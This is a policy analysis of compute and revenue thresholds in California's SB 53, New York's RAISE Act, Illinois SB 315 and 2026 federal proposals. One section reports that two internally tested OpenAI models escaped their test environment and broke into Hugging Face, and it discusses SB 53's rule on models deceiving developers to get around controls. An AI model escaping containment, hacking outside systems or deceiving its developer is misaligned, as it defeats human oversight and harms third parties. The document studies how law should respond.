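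*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is a reply from Anthropic, written by its chief science officer. Kaplan published the company's loss figures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier. Kaplan said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

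Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in posts the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. He also expected progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

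McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this information hurt Anthropic competitively. He also said a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The disclosure is more credible because it supports a rule that would burden Anthropic. If Anthropic is right about its efficiency, developers using the same amount of compute at the same time can also produce models with different capabilities.

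Anthropic did not give a figure for any individual model or say which models were below 10^26 FLOP, so readers can't tell whether its most capable models were among them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks they probably were not. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he argues that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the threshold.

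Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for its Opus 4 models. His revised guess shows how far off a careful outsider can be. It also gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, since these depend partly on outside estimates. Anthropic's statement covers only models released in 2026, so it does not settle whether Epoch was right to place Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, above 10^26 FLOP.

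The figure can be compared with California's threshold because it includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a clarification on social media that backslashN cites. backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might not need such clusters. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become three times as efficient, in which case a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it.

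Under SB 53, if any Anthropic model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer and, given its revenue, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the law's reporting duties at release apply only to "frontier models", those above 10^26, so Anthropic could release a Claude model below the threshold without publishing a summary of its risk assessment. A company whose models all stay below the threshold would not have to publish a framework either, however capable the models were.

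### Whether the threshold excluded the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger California's law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation.

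Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That test is separate from the compute threshold, which the public explanations do not give as a reason the law didn't cover the hack. SB 53 defines reportable incidents mainly by harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

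A break-in that injured nobody could therefore fall outside the reporting rules, however much compute the developer had used. If that is why the law did not apply, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference. The threshold could also have kept the law from applying if OpenAI's models were below it, but OpenAI has not said that they were. On the available evidence, McCandlish's explanation for the gap, at least as IT之家 paraphrases it, is wrong.

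The changes proposed since then mostly concern when the law applies and what developers must do. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for serious incidents. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and for wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

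California will separately review the compute threshold in a report on whether to update the law's definitions, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definition of a frontier developer should apply to developers at the frontier of AI development. When Orrick described this review in 2025, the concern was that growing training runs would bring too many developers under the law. Anthropic's disclosure raises the opposite concern, that the definition no longer covers some models at the frontier.

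### Training totals of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), so anyone can estimate training compute (C) with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. N counts every parameter in a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, but only the active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

| Model and release date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
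|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the oldest model exceeds the EU's threshold, and none comes close to California's. The totals leave out post-training and synthetic data, but adding a fifth to each total would not move any model across either threshold.

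DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3's base version beat the Llama model on most benchmarks, although it used less than a tenth of the compute and came out only five months later. At a sixfold annual improvement in efficiency, the compute needed would roughly halve in five months. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from DeepSeek-V3's design, which saves a great deal of compute by activating only some of the parameters. Meta knew of this technique but chose a dense model because it was simpler to train. A compute threshold can therefore treat two models of similar ability differently because of an engineering choice.

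These models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones. A developer who doubled both the active parameters and the training tokens of Kimi K2 would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of California's. To reach 10^26 FLOP with Kimi K2's number of active parameters, a developer would need about 520 trillion tokens, 34 times as many as Moonshot used.

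### What compute still predicts

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that compute separates strong models from weak ones at any given time. Better algorithms help developers with large budgets too. If two developers use the same methods, the one with ten times as much compute should get the more capable model. Within each Llama family, capability did rise with compute.

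A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be only about eight months behind. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.39 points, and the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year. Compute can still identify models that are far from the frontier, such as those trained with a thousandth of the leader's compute. It is much less useful for separating models on either side of 10^26 operations, where a difference in methods can outweigh a difference in compute.

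Compute also remains the main input to AI research. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource", even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments that need large numbers of chips. The compute a company controls is therefore a reasonable guide to whether it will build leading models in future. The legal thresholds measure only the compute that went into one model.

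A legislator could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. To keep covering the same capability at a sixfold annual improvement, California's threshold would have had to fall from 10^26 FLOP in September 2025 to 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and would have to reach 2.8 × 10^24 by September 2027. That would cover a training run the size of Kimi K2's. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, so the computing for a run at the 2027 threshold would cost about $2 million, which many small companies could afford.

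## Cost and revenue thresholds in American law

American legislators have mostly added a cost or revenue threshold to the compute threshold. A developer can therefore train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and still have very few duties, because it has spent or earned too little. The bills use three financial measures, which are easy to confuse.

### Training cost, total spending and revenue

Training cost is the price of the computing used to train one model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act, counts only the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. It prices that run at the average published rate for American cloud computing when training began, so a company that owns its chips cannot report a lower figure for the same run than one that rents them.

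Total compute spending is the sum of the training costs of all the frontier models a developer has trained, so it measures the developer rather than any one model and can only rise.

Revenue is the money a company takes in from all its business, including business unrelated to AI. It doesn't include investment, so a start-up can raise and spend a billion dollars on training while its revenue stays close to zero.

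| Rule | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | More than 10^26 FLOP | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million to train the model |
| RAISE Act as first signed, 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP, except for distilled models | More than $100 million to train the model ($5 million if distilled), and more than $100 million in total compute spending |
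| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties only |

Cost and revenue tests can place the heavier duties on different developers. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend $140 million on computing to train one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have covered this start-up in full, but the three current laws put it in their lighter tier. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains two models with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP each would spend $84 million on each model. The two older texts would not have covered this company, because neither model cost $100 million, but it owes the heavier duties under all three current laws.

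The second result depends on the price of computing. At twice the price, each of those models would have cost $168 million, and both older texts would have covered the company.

### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. The order targeted models that could pose a serious security risk, and it used compute as a stopgap until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters and how the model performed in adversarial tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order had no cost or revenue threshold. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

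California's SB 1047 kept the 10^26 figure and added the $100 million training-cost threshold. It covered fewer models than the order but would have required much more of their developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis of the bill that succeeded SB 1047, describes these requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance.

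If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. Since every covered model cost more than $100 million, the maximum would have been at least $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be just as dangerous.

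A cost threshold also loosens over time, and faster than a compute threshold does. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as they also report, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP about two years later. If algorithms also become six times as efficient each year, a developer who always spends just under $100 million gets the equivalent of roughly eight times as much compute each year as the year before. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could have corrected for this by updating the bill's scope through regulation. The first RAISE Act had no such mechanism.

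### New York's first attempt to cover distilled models

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version imposed duties only on "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

Before releasing a model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol that included a detailed procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure had to cover whether someone could raise that risk by modifying the model, running it with more computation or using it to create another frontier model. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. As in SB 1047, the developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first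 violation and $30 million for later ones.

Under a separate rule in the Act, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. On its face, this closed the gap that distillation creates in a compute threshold.

The $5 million threshold for distilled models would have closed very little of the gap. At $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model on examples written mostly by R1, one pass took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost roughly $1,000. Including the cost of training Alibaba's original model, the total is still only about $2.5 million. The source model also had to be a frontier model, meaning one that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, and DeepSeek's models were far below that.

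The test of total spending narrowed the rule again. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent $100 million, so the test affected only developers whose frontier models were all distilled. A start-up that spent $7 million distilling another company's best model would have had a frontier model but no duties, and it could have made about a dozen more before any duties applied. In practice the rule would mainly have covered the smaller models that large companies distil from their own flagships.

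### How SB 53 acquired its revenue threshold

SB 53 had no cost or revenue threshold when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The bill included a finding that this compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

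Amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed that finding and added a requirement of more than $100 million in annual revenue. In its July analysis, the committee said it wanted to spare smaller start-ups and noted that Governor Newsom's expert working group, which produced Bommasani and Singer's report, had found compute an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published that month.

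Only the second reason supports the amendment. The working group advised using compute as an easy first filter for entities that might deserve closer scrutiny. Developers now had to meet two conditions instead of one to be covered. Adding a condition can only narrow a law's scope, so it cannot bring in a dangerous model that the compute threshold missed.

Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no separate argument for the new figure. The amendments also created a lower tier for developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold, which required them to publish a much shorter report.

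The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which opposed SB 53, argued that it should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the working group's warning against thresholds based on the developer, which is central to a later stage of the argument over small developers. Anthropic, which supported the bill, approved of its exemptions for smaller companies.

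The September amendments also narrowed the duty to publish risk assessments. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP had to publish them for every new foundation model it released, regardless of size. The amendments limited the duty to models that exceed the threshold themselves. This change matters more now because Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than the threshold. If it has trained any model above the threshold, the July text would have required it to publish risk assessments for all of its 2026 models.

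### What counts as revenue

The final wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

The test therefore counts the revenue of a whole corporate group, from every line of business, regardless of profit. A laboratory that earns nothing is large if its parent company sells $10 billion of advertising or groceries. An outside investor's revenue does not count unless the investor controls the developer, so a start-up backed by a rich technology company can remain small.

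The working group worried that company-level thresholds would cover established firms from other industries. That concern mostly does not apply to SB 53, which combines a revenue threshold with a training compute threshold. A supermarket chain that experiments with AI would far exceed the revenue threshold, but it would have no duties under the law unless it also trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

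Because a developer's tier depends on its revenue in the previous year, a company knows in January which tier it is in, but its tier lags behind changes in its revenue. A frontier developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier throughout 2027 and become a large developer on 1 January 2028, by which time it may have released several models. A large developer whose revenue falls below $500 million leaves the upper tier the following year, even if people still use its most capable model.

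### What each tier owes under SB 53

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nothing | Publish one, comply with it and review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report when releasing a frontier model | Website, contact method, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework |
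| Risks from internal use | Nothing | Send the state summaries of any assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about compliance with the framework |
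| Staff who handle safety risks | No retaliation for reporting serious dangers or violations | An anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

None of the duties in the middle column requires a developer to test a model or to describe any tests it has run. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue can publish seven basic facts about a new model and release it, even with open weights. If it runs tests and discusses the results, it must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

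Even these lighter duties are hard to enforce. The section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it against a smaller one that hides an incident or publishes nothing. Employees of either kind of developer can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, and these suits are the main way to enforce the Act against a smaller developer.

The upper tier's testing duty depends on what the developer commits to in its own framework. The September amendments cut the maximum penalty for breaking that commitment from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

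### The annual review

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It has to keep "frontier model" and "frontier developer" up to date with the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards.

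The department can recommend almost any kind of trigger, but it cannot change the definition itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected that the department's proposals might go beyond compute and revenue to include model capabilities. The July text would have let the Attorney General change the definition by regulation starting in 2027, but the September amendments removed that power, so any change now requires a new law. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, developers would by then need only about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP when he signed it.

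The review is also poorly suited to catching risks from small developers. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The July text required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature, with a proposal, if he concluded that less well-resourced developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law has no equivalent requirement. The Department of Technology could raise the matter in its yearly report, but the law directs it to keep the definitions focused on frontier developers and, for the heavier duties, on well-resourced ones.

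### New York adopts California's definitions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

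The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on SB 53. It removed the $100 million training-cost threshold, the test of total spending and the rule on distilled models. A frontier model is now any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. A distilled model counts only if it passes 10^26 FLOP on its own. The definition includes compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention compute used to train the model that was distilled.

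Dropping the cost test brought in some developers, because anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is now at least a frontier developer, however little they spent. But the duties shrank much more than the scope grew. The law no longer bans releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and it no longer requires developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the tests. Maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again apply only to large frontier developers.

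New York kept or added several provisions that California lacks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement, renews it every two years and pays a share of the costs of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Because anyone can see which companies are missing, the list makes it harder for companies to decide privately that they are not covered, as they did under New York's earlier AI rule.

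The office can also write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028 it must report every year and recommend changes to the law where it sees a need. Accredited colleges and universities in the state are exempt to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois used the same definitions. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require annual independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

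The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires a large frontier developer to hire a third-party auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

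This is an audit of compliance, so the auditor does not have to test the model. The auditor can check whether the developer did the testing it promised in its framework, but a developer that promised little can pass having tested little. The audit still makes the framework harder to ignore, because an outsider will compare it with what the company did. California's July text contained a similar audit, starting in 2030, but the September amendments removed it. Illinois will have one starting in 2028.

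The three laws use the same thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, but impose different duties on large developers. California requires self-assessment, New York also requires registration, and Illinois requires both registration and an outside audit. A developer with less revenue must provide a basic report and incident notices under all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the combined laws a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models operate across the country. If so, the national standard does not require testing by a frontier developer with $499 million in revenue.

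A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly defines frontier models much more broadly, joining the compute and cost tests with "or" instead of "and". It covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or whose compute cost more than $100 million. The bill protects developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. Developers would therefore have a reason to want their models covered, which is unusual for a threshold in this field.

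### The federal proposals of 2026

The federal proposals of 2026 include the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and a draft from Anthropic that Politico published in October. Anthropic's draft uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the figure in the state laws. Anthropic says the threshold is for large developers, but its critics describe the draft's reach differently.

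The disagreement is over whether the draft's definition requires a developer to meet a size threshold as well as the compute threshold. Readers have to check which class of developer owes each duty, because a size threshold may apply to only some duties, as in SB 53. A statement that the draft "covers" models above 10^25 FLOP does not specify whether developers must also meet a size threshold, or for which duties.

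A size test would make much more difference at 10^25 than at 10^26. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a training run at the state threshold of 10^26 costs about $70 million, so few developers without substantial money can reach it. Many more can afford the $7 million for a run at 10^25. With a $500 million revenue test, a 10^25 threshold would mostly add models from companies that the states already regulate, including the Claude models that fall below 10^26. Without the test, a small start-up could owe the same duties as Google, as in the EU. David Sacks, a prominent critic of the draft, has objected to its effect on smaller developers, and the strength of that objection depends on whether the text includes a revenue test.

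A federal definition would also affect the states, even if Congress did not override their laws. California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A federal threshold of 10^25 could therefore lead the department to recommend the same threshold. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Illinois set a stricter condition. Under the Senate's version of SB 315, a developer can comply with the state Act by following a federal law, but only if that law has equivalent incident reporting and requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A federal law that covered more developers but did not require audits would not meet that condition, and large developers would still need an audit under Illinois law unless Congress pre-empted it.

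## The case for asking less of small developers

California's legislators exempted smaller frontier developers mainly to spare start-ups the expense. But some people want to concentrate regulation on the largest companies because they think those companies create risks that no test of a single model would reveal.

### The fixed-cost argument

A safety programme costs roughly the same whoever runs it. The developer needs people who can design tests for dangerous capabilities, lawyers who can write a safety framework, and someone to handle incident reports. A company with a hundred times the revenue does not need a hundred times as many of these people. The cost therefore takes a larger share of a small firm's income and may stop it from competing with large ones. This justifies an exemption only if the loss of competition matters more than the dangers that testing would have caught.

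*More on SB 53*, a commentary written shortly before the bill's final votes, gives the practical case for California's exemption for smaller firms. Compliance programmes of this size are expensive, so the exemption helps keep the law from protecting incumbents and may encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs. The commentary gives no figure for the expense, so the example below uses invented costs of $2 million a year for lawyers, security and reporting, plus $1 million to evaluate each new model.

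| Developer | Annual revenue | New models a year | Hypothetical cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 1 | $3 million | 15% |
| Mid-sized firm | $400 million | 3 | $5 million | 1.25% |
| Large company | $20 billion | 10 | $12 million | 0.06% |

The start-up spends a quarter as much as the large company, but the burden relative to its revenue is 250 times as heavy.

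Comparing compliance costs with revenue overstates the start-up's burden, because a young AI company mostly spends its investors' money. Its training budget is a fairer comparison. At Heim and Koessler's figure of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the start-up's $3 million in compliance costs adds about 4% to the cost of the run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million, it adds 43%. Real compliance costs could be much higher or lower, but they would still be ten times as large relative to the cost of the run at the lower threshold. The fixed-cost argument is therefore fairly weak at the states' threshold of 10^26 and much stronger at the EU's 10^25.

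Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the governor vetoed SB 1047, used the same argument to defend compute thresholds. If a law relied only on measured danger, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model. That would put many start-ups out of business and waste thousands of evaluations on models that obviously posed no risk. Compute costs money, so a compute threshold limits the tests to developers who can afford them. This works only while the threshold is expensive to reach, and the article assumed legislators would slowly raise it.

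Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information a transparency law would require, so publishing it adds little expense. That is true of a large laboratory with its own testing team, but a start-up that has never tested a model for help with biological weapons has no results to publish and would have to start testing from scratch.

A better reply is that someone else could pay for the testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised risk evaluations. If a public body tested a start-up's model, the start-up would not need to hire its own evaluators, and the public would still learn whether the model was dangerous. The fixed-cost argument is a good reason to subsidise small developers' testing, but it does not show that their models need less of it.

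*More on SB 53* makes a similar point about consistency, although its author opposes the bill and thinks its costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size. If the legislature is worried about what a model can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, because a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no safer when a start-up develops it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a similar policy for different reasons. Ball later advised the White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They argue that whether the law applies should depend on the characteristics of the company rather than those of any one model, and that the legal duties should cover all of the company's frontier AI work.

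They argue that many of the risks don't come from the properties of a single model. A developer might guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. A company might use a model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, alongside other systems that change what it can do. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent that lacks sensitive biological data and a weaker model that has it. Testing each model separately before release would miss all of these risks.

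Some writers compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drugs rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory, so regulators approve them one at a time. An AI company is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models, and the software and safeguards around them, long after release.

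Ball and Ramakrishnan give an example of a trigger based on research and development spending rather than revenue. The law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They say legislators could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the test with a compute threshold for models.

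Whether a threshold is based on spending or revenue changes which developers it covers. Suppose a laboratory that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP earns $50 million a year and spends $1.5 billion of investors' money on AI research. SB 53, which goes by revenue, puts it in the lighter tier, while the $1 billion spending test would cover it in full. SB 53 would fully cover a company with $2 billion in revenue, $300 million in AI research spending and one model above 10^26 FLOP, but the spending test would not. A spending test spares companies that do little AI research, and the amount of research they do is more relevant to risk than how much they sell. It also gives early notice, because a company knows its research budget before it trains anything.

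A spending test is also hard to define. The sample text counts research that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at models with reasoning abilities comparable to those of a typical human. A company that spends around $1 billion on many kinds of AI could argue that some of its projects were aimed at less capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do consider a cruder form of evasion, in which a developer splits its spending among several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier.

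Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and modify their models, so a duty that applies to each new one invites arguments over which models are new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a large developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and on the tests it used to find them. Anthropic would then have to report even on its Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, which SB 53's duty to publish risk assessments doesn't cover.

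The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach might then be inadequate and that they have no very good answer. If only a few firms behind the frontier could build such models, a second set of rules might cover them. If many could, the law might have to restrict who may own or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

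Their argument is a good reason to impose extra duties on large companies, but not to exempt small ones entirely. A law could require the largest developers to protect their secrets and monitor their internal use of AI, and still require anyone who releases a sufficiently capable model to test it first. Some of the company-wide risks also apply to small developers. For example, a start-up with two security staff may be more vulnerable than Google to the theft of a dangerous model.

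### What a small regulator can watch

A regulator that receives hundreds of reports may overlook the few that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and think government should concentrate its limited expertise on them. More money would not solve the problem quickly, because officials with technical skills are scarce. A compute threshold that covers more models each year would give the same officials more models to review. They would also have to investigate how developers count their compute, since a company near the threshold has a reason to undercount.

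California's experts heard similar doubts in public comments, which Bommasani and colleagues summarise. Several people questioned whether the state had the expertise to regulate AI, and some thought that weak capacity could make new rules useless or even harmful. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that incident-reporting systems in other fields have collected so many reports that officials could not pick out the important ones. Reviewing reports is also expensive. One estimate put the federal government's cost of handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the billions of dollars over ten years, although the benefits probably far exceed that.

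The case for monitoring only the leading developers also depends on dangerous abilities appearing in their models first. That is usually what happens, so a regulator that follows these companies will learn early which abilities to worry about. But that knowledge is of limited use if the next developer to reach the same ability, perhaps a year later and with open weights, has no duty to test for it.

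A shortage of officials is a better argument for supervising small developers lightly than for exempting them from testing. The shortage limits how many reports a regulator can read, but developers can still run the tests. A law could require every developer of a capable model to test it, keep the results and report only the alarming ones. Officials could then study the largest companies in detail and inspect a sample of the rest. They could also charge for supervision, as New York will do with large developers.

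### Sacks and the threshold of 10^25

These arguments became more pressing in October 2026, when Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal bill with a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, responded the next day in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill applied only to true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

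Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading frontier models. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore also apply to developers of much weaker ones. Well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers, and would gain a competitive advantage over them.

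The hundredfold gap in compute translates into a much smaller gap in ability. On the scale that Ho and colleagues devised, a tenfold gap equals a little over eight months of progress. If a developer had equally good methods and a hundredth of the leaders' compute, its models would therefore be roughly 17 months behind, or about as capable as the best models in mid-2025. That year, several companies added safeguards to stop their models from helping with biological or chemical weapons. The estimate is rough, and many small developers have worse methods, but it suggests that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could be worth testing.

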